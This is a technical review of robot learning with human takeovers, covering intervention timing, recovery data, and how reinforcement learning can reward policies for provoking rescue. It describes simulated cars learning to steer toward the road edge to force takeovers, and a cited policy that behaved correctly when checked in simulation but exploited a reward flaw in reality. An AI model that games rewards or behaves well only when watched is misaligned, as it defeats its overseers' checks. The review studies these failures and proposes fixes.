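In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place. The object lay in an unfamiliar pose, so the starting policy could open the drawer but had trouble with the grasp. An expert took over at one of six fixed times and completed the attempt, giving one dataset for each takeover time. The team then trained a copy of the starting policy on each dataset, using equal numbers of expert actions. The policy succeeded without help in 42 percent of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78 percent when the expert had waited until step 80. With an immediate takeover, much of the data shows the expert opening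 the drawer, which the policy could already do.

That result supports waiting, but only until the policy reaches the part of the task it can't do. In a broader comparison across 15 combinations of tasks and policies, Zhao and colleagues imitated human takeovers with a rule that triggered a takeover after a failure. Policies trained on these late takeovers succeeded 47 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent for policies trained on full demonstrations. Policies trained with their own method, which is designed to request help just before the difficult part, averaged 70 percent. The effect of timing is harder to isolate here than in the drawer experiment because the methods also differed in which attempts led to a takeover.

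Zhu and colleagues varied how long an expert waited to take over after a policy controlling a simulated humanoid made an error. The expert took over when the policy's total error over a window of recent steps passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a longer delay. The team trained HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size.

| Delay before takeover | Average reward of the trained policy | Early terminations |
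| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

Longer delays before the expert took over made the policy worse. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the example of a car that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes the wheel just before the crash, the policy learns to escape from the tree but may not learn to stay on the path.

The two experiments seem to disagree about early takeovers because "early" means different things in them. The earliest takeover in the drawer task came before anything had gone wrong, while every takeover in the humanoid task followed an error. Both results fit the idea that a policy learns most from imitation when the expert's actions start just before the behavior the policy lacks. Neither experiment tested whether the trained policy could recover from serious errors, which is where data from late takeovers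 should help most.

Learning methods that can use failures may benefit more from letting some attempts continue without a takeover. In the driving simulator, Zhu and colleagues trained a cost function to steer the policy away from states that tend to lead to takeovers. They then added runs in which nobody supervised the car and labeled every crash or road departure as the worst kind of error. On the highway task, the share of test runs that ended early fell from 50 to 34 percent. The added runs also made the dataset larger, so the failures may not account for all of the improvement.

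In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), experimenters working with physical robots noticed that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well training converged, especially with HIL-SERL and a related method. They advise operators to let a robot that has gone badly off course keep exploring, within safety limits, until the attempt runs out of time. The operator should take control from the start and demonstrate the whole task only after five failed attempts in a row. The paper concedes that people can't follow this procedure strictly in practice.

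## Recording recovery on purpose

Early takeovers keep recovery out of the training data, but operators can also record it on purpose. The policy can learn from these recordings to avoid a mistake, such as dropping a cup, or to recover after making one.

A policy working alone needs both, especially when a task consists of several sub-tasks that all have to succeed. Suppose one try at a sub-task succeeds with probability a, and that after a failed try the robot gets back to a position from which it can try again with probability r. With unlimited time, the robot finishes the sub-task with probability

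a / (1 − (1 − a)r)

For a task with five such sub-tasks in a row, the formula gives these success rates:

| | Never recovers (r = 0) | Usually recovers (r = 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each try succeeds half the time (a = 50%) | 3% | 62% |
| Each try usually succeeds (a = 90%) | 59% | 95% |

In this example, a weak policy gains about as much from learning to recover as from learning to avoid mistakes. But recovery takes time, since the policy in the upper right corner needs about 1.8 tries per sub-task and the one below it needs 1.1. Some mistakes, such as breaking a cup, also can't be undone, so only learning to avoid them helps.

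### Going back before going on

*RaC* is a set of rules for recording takeovers that contain recovery. It works like this:

1. People record ordinary demonstrations, and a first policy learns from them.
2. The policy runs while an operator watches. When failure looks imminent, the operator presses a button on a virtual-reality controller and takes over.
3. The operator moves the robot back to a state like those that came earlier in the demonstrations. A heatmap laid over the camera picture shows where the grippers spent their time in the first demonstrations.
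4. From there, the operator completes the current sub-task.
5. The attempt ends, even if later sub-tasks remain.
6. A new policy learns from the demonstrations, the operator's frames and any attempts that the old policy completed without a takeover. The next round begins.

If the robot fails to get a hanger into a shirt's collar, for example, the operator backs the hanger away and then inserts it again. Under HG-DAgger, the operator can instead continue from wherever the robot got stuck, and the policy then has to learn a precise new movement from an unfamiliar position. Backing away is easier to learn because the hanger can end up almost anywhere above the shirt, whereas only a few positions put it inside the collar. The reinsertion also starts from a position that the policy often reaches by itself, so it adds to the examples of doing the sub-task properly.

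Ending the attempt keeps the policy from practicing later sub-tasks in positions the operator arranged instead of the ones it will reach when it works alone. It also leaves the operator more time for the early sub-tasks, which the policy has to get through first.

The team tested the rules on a two-armed robot with three physical tasks of five to seven sub-tasks each: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeout box. They tested a fourth task, assembling blocks, in simulation. After training on five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 attempts. The team compares this with 75 percent for ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system trained on about 89 hours of demonstrations, and roughly 64 percent for GR-3, trained on 116 hours.

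These comparisons between laboratories are rough. The 89-hour figure is based on one minute per demonstration and leaves out 3,313 demonstrations of a harder version of the task, which the ALOHA policy also trained on. The GR-3 figure comes from measuring the bars in a published diagram, and that robot also had to turn its base towards the clothes rack. With 60 attempts, the 78.3 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not evidence of a higher success rate than ALOHA's, though the saving in data is much clearer.

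In a better-controlled comparison using the same robot and the shirt task, training on ordinary demonstrations took at least twice as much data as *RaC* to reach the same performance, so the tenfold saving depends on the comparison with other laboratories. HG-DAgger did better than ordinary demonstrations but worse than *RaC*. Policies trained with an operator ready to take over therefore worked better alone than those trained only on demonstrations, the opposite of what dependence on rescue would produce.

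In the simulated task, when operators were not told to go back first, they recorded 3 to 10 frames of continuing the task for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell in later rounds. With the instruction, the ratio stayed between 1 and 2. In the same task, ending the attempt after the takeover produced better policies than letting the policy continue, for the same amount of data. Ordinary demonstrations also contain little recovery. In a one percent sample of DROID, a widely used dataset of robot demonstrations, only 3.68 percent of the recordings contained any.

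### Showing what the policy should have done

Moving the arm back doesn't undo everything. For example, an object the policy dropped is still on the table. After some corrections, Ankile and colleagues added demonstrations of the whole task, which they call counterfactual demonstrations. These begin with the objects back in their starting positions, so they also show how to avoid the mistake.

The operator chose when to record a counterfactual demonstration. If the policy needed only a nudge, the correction already showed the right behavior, so a counterfactual demonstration was unnecessary. In the first round of the pen task, 12 of the 50 recorded attempts were counterfactual demonstrations, which replaced attempts from new starting positions.

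Counterfactual demonstrations gave the policy a 24-point lead after that round, but the lead was gone after the next one. Ankile and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations help most at the beginning, when corrections from difficult starting positions may show how to recover but not how to complete the task. An early policy can go so wrong that the correction is mostly recovery. As the policy improves, it presumably gets further before it needs help, and more of the corrections show the behavior it lacks. The version without counterfactual demonstrations also accumulates more corrections each round, including some from starting positions that the other version skipped.

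The early advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The difference was 19 successes against 7 in 50 attempts, and each figure comes from a single training run, so an unlucky run could have exaggerated it. The two versions also had unequal amounts of human data. The 12 counterfactual demonstrations contained 2,380 frames of human control, more than the 2,157 frames from all the corrections in the other 38 attempts. Some of the benefit may come from the extra frames, which would matter less as the dataset grew.

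Other tasks show the same pattern more weakly. When the robot had to place a nut on a peg, it succeeded 34 percent of the time with counterfactual demonstrations and 28 percent without them after one round. After two rounds, the rates were 54 and 40 percent, and by the third and fourth rounds they were about level. In simulation, adding counterfactual demonstrations to the full method raised success from 92.7 to 93.5 percent.

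### Filming people instead of steering robots

Recording recovery with a robot is slow because someone has to set up a failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and put everything back. In *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people recovered from staged failures with their own hands while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. In one task, a person would arrange trash on a table as if a first sweep had missed it, record the sweep that gathered it, and move on to the next arrangement. The other three tasks were pushing a brush into a tube, placing a disk in a groove and stacking cubes.

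People recorded 516.5 usable recoveries per operator hour by hand, 10.5 times the 49.0 they recorded with the robot. These figures include the time for setup, resets and discarded recordings. The speed comes mainly from using hands, since ordinary demonstrations were also faster to record that way, at 504.3 an hour compared with 62.0 with the robot.

A recording of a hand is worth less to a robot than a recording of the robot itself, because hands and grippers move and grip differently. Ge and colleagues therefore use only the size and timing of the correcting movement. They take the positions P₀, P₁ and so on of the hand or gripper over a short stretch of the recovery and reduce them to four numbers:

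cₖ = ‖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ (Pⱼ − P₀) / s ‖

Here s adjusts for the different scales of human and robot movement, and the weights wₖⱼ follow the k-th of four slow cosine waves. The bars ‖ ‖ keep only the length of the result, so the policy has to learn its direction from robot data. The network learns to predict the four numbers from what the robot senses, along with the probability that the robot needs to recover. The higher that probability, the more the four numbers influence the robot's actions.

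The team tested each policy in 80 attempts from ordinary starting positions and 80 from staged failures. All policies learned from 50 ordinary robot demonstrations plus the data listed in the first column.

| Added training data | Success from ordinary starts | Success from staged failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary demonstrations by hand | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 recoveries by hand | 42.5% | 8.8% |
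| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 ordinary demonstrations by hand | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 recoveries by hand, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, used through the four numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Policies trained only on ordinary demonstrations did not learn to recover from these failures. Adding recoveries done by hand helped little unless the training data also included robot recoveries. The last two rows use the same data, so the difference between them comes from the method, although their 95 percent confidence intervals for staged failures overlap and the team trained each policy only once.

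Another control compared policies whose training data took equal effort to collect, counting ten recoveries by hand as one with the robot. A policy trained on 80 robot recoveries succeeded from 60 percent of the staged failures. The success rate was 85 percent with 50 robot recoveries and 300 by hand, but fell to 75 percent with 20 robot recoveries and 600 by hand.

Robot recoveries also appear to help from ordinary starting positions, where success rose from 37.5 to 56.3 percent. But no policy was trained with 50 extra ordinary robot demonstrations instead, so the improvement could come from doubling the robot data. Recovery training can also reduce success from ordinary starts, which fell from 80 to 70 percent when the four numbers influenced the robot's actions all the time.

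### Staged failures and the policy's own

Failures that people stage may differ from those a policy causes, which is why *RaC* records takeovers while the policy is running. Ge and colleagues' results can't show whether this difference matters, because they tested on new arrangements of the same kinds of failure they had staged for training, such as a brush held beside the tube after a missed insertion.

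Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, offer some evidence that policies differ in which failures they can recover from. They took failed simulated attempts, replayed the actions up to the failure and let six policies continue from there. On one of their two sets of tasks, policies recovered from their own failures 15 to 20 percent of the time, while the best of the other policies succeeded from the same states 58 to 70 percent of the time. The gap is partly due to selection, because the team chose states from which the original policy had failed to recover. Still, many of these states were recoverable, and someone staging failures by hand can't easily know which ones a particular policy will have trouble recovering from.

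A policy's failures also change as it learns. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, argues that a fixed set of recovery recordings can stop matching the policy's weaknesses. In simulated experiments, an AI model acts as the operator and corrects the current policy's own failures. After each correction, the policy tries to continue. If it can't, the AI model extends the correction from the point where the correction ended. After further training with these corrections, a policy completed 88 of 100 attempts, compared with 78 after the same amount of further training on the original data. In an earlier experiment with another policy, the figures were 112 and 102 of 130. These results support correcting a policy's own failures, but the experiments didn't compare fresh corrections with old ones.

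Using real failures isn't always enough. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failure states that six robot models had produced in simulation. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from a separate set of failures, and the team added these to the training data of two of the models. The success rate from failure states rose by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task group, and never exceeded 34 percent.

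Success depended heavily on the kind of failure. When the robot only had to repeat a movement, such as after a missed grasp, the six models succeeded in 7 to 57 percent of attempts before the extra training. When the failure had moved something else into the way, they never succeeded in more than 12.4 percent. Backing away helps the robot retry a grasp but doesn't clear an obstacle, so the argument that going back is easier than finishing the sub-task applies best to failures that leave the scene mostly intact.

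The benefit of going back is easier to see when the objects return to their earlier positions along with the robot. Li and colleagues restarted a policy called π0.5 from 30 steps before each failure state, with every object where it had been then, and its success rate rose from 64.4 to 74.0 percent. An operator with a physical robot would have to move the objects back as well as the robot.

### Good at recovering, still making mistakes

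A policy can be good at avoiding mistakes and poor at recovering from them, or the reverse. In tests by Li and colleagues, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8 percent of attempts from ordinary starting positions but only 48.0 percent from failure states. For π0.5, the figures were 94.2 and 64.4 percent. UnifoLM would complete more attempts than π0.5 unless something put more than about 22 percent of them into failure states like those in the test.

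Training robots to recover from mistakes does not reliably teach them to avoid them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on recoveries, and the models' success rates from ordinary starting positions changed by between −2.9 and +2.2 percentage points. One model had little room to improve, but the other started at 76 percent on the hardest group of tasks and reached only 77 percent.

As the success rate rose in later rounds of *RaC*, so did the average number of recoveries in each successful attempt. The paper presents this as a benefit of being able to try again, which it probably is, but a policy that was mainly learning to avoid mistakes would need fewer recoveries over time. In the simulated task, successful attempts by the *RaC* policy also took longer than those by policies trained with the other methods.

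Success rates alone can hide these repeated mistakes. Ge and colleagues gave the robot up to five minutes per trial and let it retry, so a policy that missed four times before inserting the brush would have counted as successful, just like one that inserted it on the first try.

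## How reinforcement learning can reward being rescued

When an operator takes over and completes the task, the attempt counts as a success, and the reinforcement learning algorithm divides the credit among the actions that came before. If the action that made the operator step in gets some of that credit, training makes that action more likely.

### How the reward reaches the mistake

The Bellman update moves the critic's estimate of an action's value towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of what came next. The update does not depend on who was in control, so a state that usually leads to success gets a high value even if it does so only because an operator takes over there.

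Suppose a robot arm has to put a coffee pod into a machine and receives a reward of 1 if the pod ends up in place. A careful approach succeeds 60 percent of the time, and when it fails, the pod falls out of reach before the operator can react. A reckless approach always jams the pod against the rim. The operator then takes over and succeeds 95 percent of the time. With the discount factor γ set to 1 for simplicity, training goes like this:

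1. The operator seats the pod in 95 of every 100 attempts that reach the jammed position, so the value of that position rises to 0.95.
2. The reckless approach earns no reward by itself, but it leads to the jammed position. Its value moves towards 0 + 0.95.
3. The careful approach ends in success 60 times out of 100, so its value settles at 0.60.
4. The policy shifts towards the action with the higher value, which is the reckless one.

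Without an operator, the pod stays jammed and the reckless approach is worth 0. Training has turned a policy that worked 60 percent of the time into one that never works alone. The training log still shows an improvement, because the success rate with an operator present has risen from 60 to 95 percent.

The result depends on which failures the operator can rescue. If the operator also catches every failure of the careful approach and completes 95 percent of those attempts, the careful approach is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.98.

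| | Nobody there | Operator rescues only jammed pods | Operator rescues every kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful approach | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Reckless approach | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The careful approach keeps the higher value when the operator rescues all failures equally well. The reckless approach overtakes it only if the operator catches less than about 92 percent of the careful approach's failures. But even a perfect operator reduces the careful approach's lead from 0.60 to 0.03, and other small advantages can then make recklessness the better choice. If γ is 0.99, so that later reward counts for less, reckless attempts only have to finish four steps sooner to have the higher value. Discounting can also favor the careful approach. When the operator rescues only jammed pods, the careful approach regains the lead if a rescue makes the attempt at least 46 steps longer.

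### Cars that steered for the edge of the road

The clearest demonstrations come from driving simulators. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car under a guardian, a driving policy prepared beforehand. The guardian checked every action the car proposed and substituted its own if its probability of choosing the proposed action was below a set threshold. The car earned reward for moving along its route and 20 points for reaching the destination, whether it or the guardian was driving.

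Peng and colleagues warn that without a limit on takeovers, a policy can collect high reward by always acting dangerously, because the guardian then does the driving. Their method, EGPO, includes a term that limits takeovers. When they removed it, takeovers became extremely frequent and the car learned to drive straight at the boundary of the road. In tests on unfamiliar roads with no guardian, the policies from all five training runs without the term failed to reach the destination every time, while the full method succeeded 85 percent of the time. The average total reward was 38 without the term and 388 with it.

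The comparison overstates the harm done by rewarding rescue, because the car also learns from takeovers which actions are dangerous. When the team set the reward to zero, so that the car could learn only from takeovers, it still succeeded alone 79 percent of the time. Removing the limit therefore took away valuable information as well as a deterrent.

Comparing these results with those of cars that never had a guardian comes closer to the matched-training test. The same basic learning algorithm, when trained without a guardian, produced policies that succeeded 68 percent of the time. Adding a guardian with no limit on takeovers reduced the success rate to zero. The match is inexact, since the unguarded cars lost reward for collisions and EGPO's critic has an extra term that favors the guardian's actions, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole 68-point drop.

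In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Li, Peng and Zhou replaced the guardian with a person at a steering wheel and removed the reward. Whenever the driver takes over, their method, HACO, trains the critic to rate the driver's action above the car's, and the Bellman update spreads these ratings to earlier steps. Without a penalty for causing takeovers, the car again drove straight towards the boundary and never succeeded alone. The full method succeeded 83 percent of the time. The problem can therefore arise without an explicit reward if training passes value back through a takeover. Li, Peng and Zhou explain that their critic measures the value of the car and driver together rather than the car alone.

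A car can fail every test alone for different reasons. When they gave every takeover the same fixed penalty in another test, the car stayed parked at its starting point and also scored zero. The more specific evidence that training rewarded rescue is that the other cars headed for the place where a takeover was certain.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) built on HACO and added a cost for disrupting the traffic behind the car. The version without a takeover cost also drove towards the boundary.

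| | Who could take over | Success alone, full method | Success alone, no takeover limit or cost | Training runs without limit or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | A trained driving policy | 85% | 0% | 5 |
| Li, Peng and Zhou | A person | 83% | 0% | 1 |
| Huang, Sheng and colleagues | A person | 85% | 2% | 1 |

The last row adds little independent evidence. It comes from the same simulator and a very similar algorithm, and the two studies report nearly identical results on the tests they share. For example, both report 39.7 percent success for a version in which the driver took over less often.

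The more an operator drives, the further the training experience can move from what the policy would experience alone. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, prove an upper limit on this difference. Write D for the difference between the states visited in training and those the policy would visit alone, and d(s) for the disagreement between the operator's and the policy's choice of action in state s. Both run from 0 to 2. Then

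D ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × E[T(s) d(s)]

where T(s) is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the training steps. Fewer takeovers make the limit tighter, but it is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and an operator who disagrees completely with the policy, it rules nothing out once the operator controls just over 1 percent of the steps.

### Which algorithms exploit an override

Some reinforcement learning algorithms exploit takeovers and others ignore them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which do which. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To this they add a function

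P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is just the policy's own probability π(a|s). They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. It covers operators who take over, and also damaged motors or software that blocks certain movements.

The algorithms differ in how they account for what happens after an action. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep the ones that earn the most reward. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action comes next. Sarsa uses a particular next action, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of the algorithm. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the robot executed, even if the operator chose it, while virtual Sarsa uses one that the policy would have chosen.

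Their results give the following values for the coffee pod, assuming that the operator rescues only jammed pods and that none of the policy's own actions can free one.

| Algorithm | What counts as following the reckless approach | Value of the reckless approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution strategies | Everything up to the end of the attempt | 0.95 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The operator's action | 0.95 |
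| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own next action | 0 |
| Q-learning | The policy's best possible next action | 0 |

The first two algorithms choose the reckless approach and the last two choose the careful one. If the policy could perform the same recovery as the operator, Q-learning would also value the reckless approach at 0.95. But it would then learn to perform the recovery itself, so that value would still be accurate without an operator present.

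Empirical Sarsa can favor actions that lead to states where the operator will help. However, it gives no credit for proposing a bad action that the operator immediately replaces, because its calculation uses the replacement. Evolution strategies can exploit both the later help and the immediate replacement.

Langlois and Everitt confirmed the differences in a small experiment where the override was a punishment. A program could do a task in simulation, or in reality for a higher reward. In either, it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the program lost 3 points.

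Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced policies that chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and were repeatedly caught. Empirical Sarsa's policy chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task as intended in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This combination earned the most reward. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

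### Why ignoring takeovers is harder in practice

The proof that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are unaffected by overrides requires every action to occur repeatedly in every state. Takeovers prevent this. If the operator always takes control when the pod jams, the policy never acts in the jammed position, so the data don't include its failures there. Early takeovers leave the same gap in imitation learning, but in reinforcement learning the gap also distorts the critic.

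A neural-network critic still estimates the value of actions missing from its training data, based on similar actions in the data. In the jammed position, all the similar actions are the operator's, and they nearly always led to success. If the critic values the policy's action there at 0.80, the Bellman update passes 0.80 back to the reckless approach, which then scores higher than the careful one at 0.60. Any estimate above 0.60 has the same effect.

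This may explain the result of Peng and colleagues. Their critic estimates future reward using the policy's own next action, as virtual Sarsa does, so in theory the guardian should not have affected its estimates. But the guardian was there to stop the car from carrying out dangerous actions, so the critic had little data on what those actions lead to.

How a system records takeovers also matters. Suppose the log pairs the action the policy proposed with the outcome of the operator's action. In this data, pods appear to free themselves from the rim no matter what the policy does, so even Q-learning would value the reckless approach at 0.95.

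Langlois and Everitt discuss this choice using a simulated game in which a character can drink whisky for a small reward but afterwards often moves at random. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it ignores the later interference with its actions. If the log stored the intended actions instead of the executed ones, Q-learning would account for the drunkenness and avoid the whisky. That change is an improvement in the game, where the drunkenness persists after training, but it would be a mistake for a robot whose operator will later leave.

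### Evidence from robot arms and humanoids

HIL-SERL's critic also estimates future reward using the policy's own next action, so whether it overvalues mistakes depends on how well it estimates the value of actions that takeovers cut short. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that it does. They divide a successful attempt with a takeover into normal progress, the policy's mistakes and the operator's recovery. The Bellman update passes the final reward back through all three, although the mistakes contributed nothing to the success.

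On five tasks with a physical arm, HIL-SERL succeeded 58.0 percent of the time on average. A version that assigned lower value to the mistakes succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, and the share of time steps under the operator's control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. The lower values can't explain all of this improvement, because the new version also trained the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from its own. The method identified mistakes such as hesitating during an insertion, grasping wrongly and drifting off course. These look like ordinary clumsiness. Unlike with the cars' steering, there is no sign that training had favored them because they led to takeovers.

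The risk is more direct when a critic learns from the total reward of recorded attempts, because that total includes the operator's success. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReF-HIL* that a later human recovery can then raise the value the critic assigns to the policy's earlier mistakes. Their method counters this by giving lower ratings to the actions just before a takeover. After training with takeovers on five tasks, their robot arm succeeded without help in 91.7 to 100 percent of attempts.

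Robots can also do well without such a safeguard. With HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues reached 100 percent success on nearly all their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on physical robots. The total time under human control fell sharply during training. If training had mainly rewarded rescue, that time should have stayed high or grown, as it did for the simulated car with unlimited takeovers.

One likely reason for the difference is how the operators behaved. Luo and colleagues made long but infrequent corrections early in training and short ones later. Between corrections, the policy had time to act on its own and fail, and those failures let the critic learn to assign mistakes a lower value. The guardian in the driving simulator checked every step and could keep taking over indefinitely.

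On a humanoid robot, adding human data made the critic less optimistic. *ROVE* (2026) compares two critics on the same recording of a robot wiping handwriting off a board. The critic trained only on the robot's own attempts overvalued moments when the board was still partly covered. The critic also trained on videos of human experience rated these moments lower and tracked the real progress better. This shows that adding human successes to the data doesn't automatically inflate a critic's estimates, but the comparison uses a single recording and doesn't test what happens to the value of an action that provokes a takeover.

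The evidence suggests that physical robots overvalue mistakes and learn more slowly, which is a much milder problem than the complete failure of the simulated cars.

### A reward for rescue is not a wish for rescue

In the coffee pod example, training compares two averages, 0.95 and 0.60, and makes the action with the higher one more likely. This involves no deception, and it can happen without the policy representing the operator in any way. Researchers still often describe such behavior in terms of motives. Peng and colleagues write that the policy "deceives" the guardian, and Li, Peng and Zhou write that it learns to "abuse" the human driver.

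The simulated car that learned from a human driver couldn't detect whether the driver was present. Its inputs were its own motion and position on the road, directions to its destination and 240 distance measurements to nearby vehicles. In training, it drove towards the boundary, which brought a takeover. It did the same in tests, where this could only end in failure. A habit reinforced in training would produce this pattern. A robot that sought rescue would have no reason to leave the road if it knew nobody could rescue it, but this car had no way of knowing that.

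More strategic behavior doesn't prove intention either. The policy that behaved as intended in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality looks as if it understood its supervisor, but evolution strategies found it by making random changes and keeping those that raised the total reward. The practical question for engineers is therefore which successes to credit to the policy during training, and they can change that without settling what, if anything, a robot wants.

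### Why imitating corrections doesn't create this incentive

In pure imitation, what the policy learns from a frame doesn't depend on what happens later in the attempt. HG-DAgger keeps only the operator's frames, so the reckless approach to the coffee machine never enters the training data. A learner that copies every frame would copy the reckless approach too, but only as often as it occurred, even if the operator later succeeded.

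The incentive returns if engineers choose which of the policy's own attempts to copy by their outcome. Suppose a policy starts by choosing the careful and reckless approaches equally often. After each round, a new policy copies only the attempts that ended in success, including the rescued ones. Since 95 percent of reckless attempts are copied and only 60 percent of careful ones are, the share of reckless attempts rises to 61 percent after one round and 91 percent after five. Each round trains by imitation, but selecting attempts by outcome works like a reward. *RaC* avoids this by keeping the policy's attempts only if they succeeded without a takeover, and HiL-IDQL avoids it by training the policy only on the operator's frames.

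Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a policy that works well alone. In the driving simulator, Li, Peng and Zhou also trained two imitation learners with a human driver ready to take over. HG-DAgger succeeded alone in 4 percent of tests and Intervention Weighted Regression in 64 percent. Each result comes from a single training run. Luo and colleagues found that their HG-DAgger policies needed more frequent corrections than those trained with reinforcement learning, and that total time under human control didn't always fall. So frequent takeovers late in training don't prove that a robot has learned to provoke them.

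## Training signals that give no credit for being rescued

The reckless approach to the coffee machine looks good in training because the critic counts the operator's successes as the policy's own. Write S for the share of attempts that succeed untouched, H for the takeover rate and k for the share of takeovers that the operator completes. An ordinary critic then values an approach at

S + kH

Without an operator, the same approach is worth S + qH, where q is the share of taken-over attempts that the policy would have completed on its own. The reckless approach is worth 0.95 with an operator and 0 without one. The careful approach is worth 0.60 in both cases, as long as its failures happen too fast for the operator to help.

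The training data don't contain q, so every repair depends on an assumption about it. HIL-SERL's reward comes from a classifier that Luo and colleagues trained to recognize a finished task. The reward is the same whether the policy or the operator finished the task, which in effect assumes that the policy would have done as well as the operator.

### Charging for takeovers

The simplest fix subtracts a penalty c from the reward at each takeover, which changes the value to S + (k − c)H. The reckless approach then has a value of 0.95 − c, so the careful approach has the higher value only if c exceeds 0.35.

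| Cost per takeover | Reckless | Careful, if only jammed pods are rescued | Careful, if every failure is rescued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.45 | −1.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.95 exactly cancels what the operator adds, so all the values match what the policy would achieve alone. But to set the penalty, the designer would have to know the operator's success rate, and no single penalty works if the operator is better at freeing jammed pods than at picking up dropped ones.

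What the system penalizes also matters. In their main simulated experiments, Ankile and colleagues subtract 1 from the critic's reward for every frame under the operator's control, so a long takeover can lower the total reward by far more than a success raises it. Their critics for physical robots have no such penalty.

Peng and colleagues avoid choosing the penalty for a takeover by hand. Their driving system, EGPO, uses a multiplier that grows while takeovers exceed a set limit and shrinks when they fall below it. If the limit for the coffee task were a takeover in 10 percent of attempts, a policy that always jams the pod would push the multiplier up until it passed 0.35 and the careful approach became more valuable. This works only if the policy can meet the limit. If the operator rescues every failure, even the careful approach needs a takeover in 40 percent of attempts, so the multiplier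 keeps growing.

### Takeovers as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses no task reward. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The Bellman update spreads the penalty to earlier steps, and the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers.

Ignoring discounting, an approach is now worth −H, which is −1 for the reckless approach and 0 for the careful one. Success earns nothing, so a rescue can't pass on any credit. But failures that the operator doesn't catch aren't penalized either. A perfect approach would also be worth 0, so training would not favor it over the careful approach, which fails 40 percent of the time.

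The method therefore depends on when the operator steps in. In simulation, the team used computer programs as experts. One kind usually took over, for example 95 percent of the time, when its action had a clearly higher value than the policy's under a reference value function, and rarely otherwise. The other kind took over at random. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, the average score was 78 with well-timed takeovers and 35 with random ones, where a reference expert scores 100. Behavioral cloning scored 54, so learning from random takeovers was worse than ignoring them.

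When the timing is good, the corrections themselves can be poor. With an expert that scored only about 10 on the pen task, RLIF still reached 64, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's actions. The team's theory gives a reason. Under its assumptions, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the expert's own behavior, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy, which underlies the expert's judgment of when to step in. The last term depends on δ, the margin the expert tolerates before taking over, and ε, how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the reference policy. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only V* − V_exp, whereas this one also includes V_ref, so someone who steers a robot clumsily but recognizes bad steering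 can still teach it well.

Results with human operators are mixed. On a physical arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters in six rounds, about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time. But in experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF learned neither task within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. People tend to react after progress has stalled for a while, so the penalty may apply to an action that was no worse than the ones before it. But HIL-SERL also failed within the same number of steps, so the takeover reward may not be the cause.

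### Crediting only what follows the last takeover

Another repair keeps the task reward but limits which actions receive it. HABC, the method that Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, propose, divides each attempt according to who was in control:

- If the policy acted alone throughout, all its actions receive the outcome, success or failure.
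- If the operator took over, only the policy's actions after the last takeover receive it.
- The policy's earlier actions receive no outcome at all.
- The operator's actions don't receive it either, but the policy learns to imitate them.

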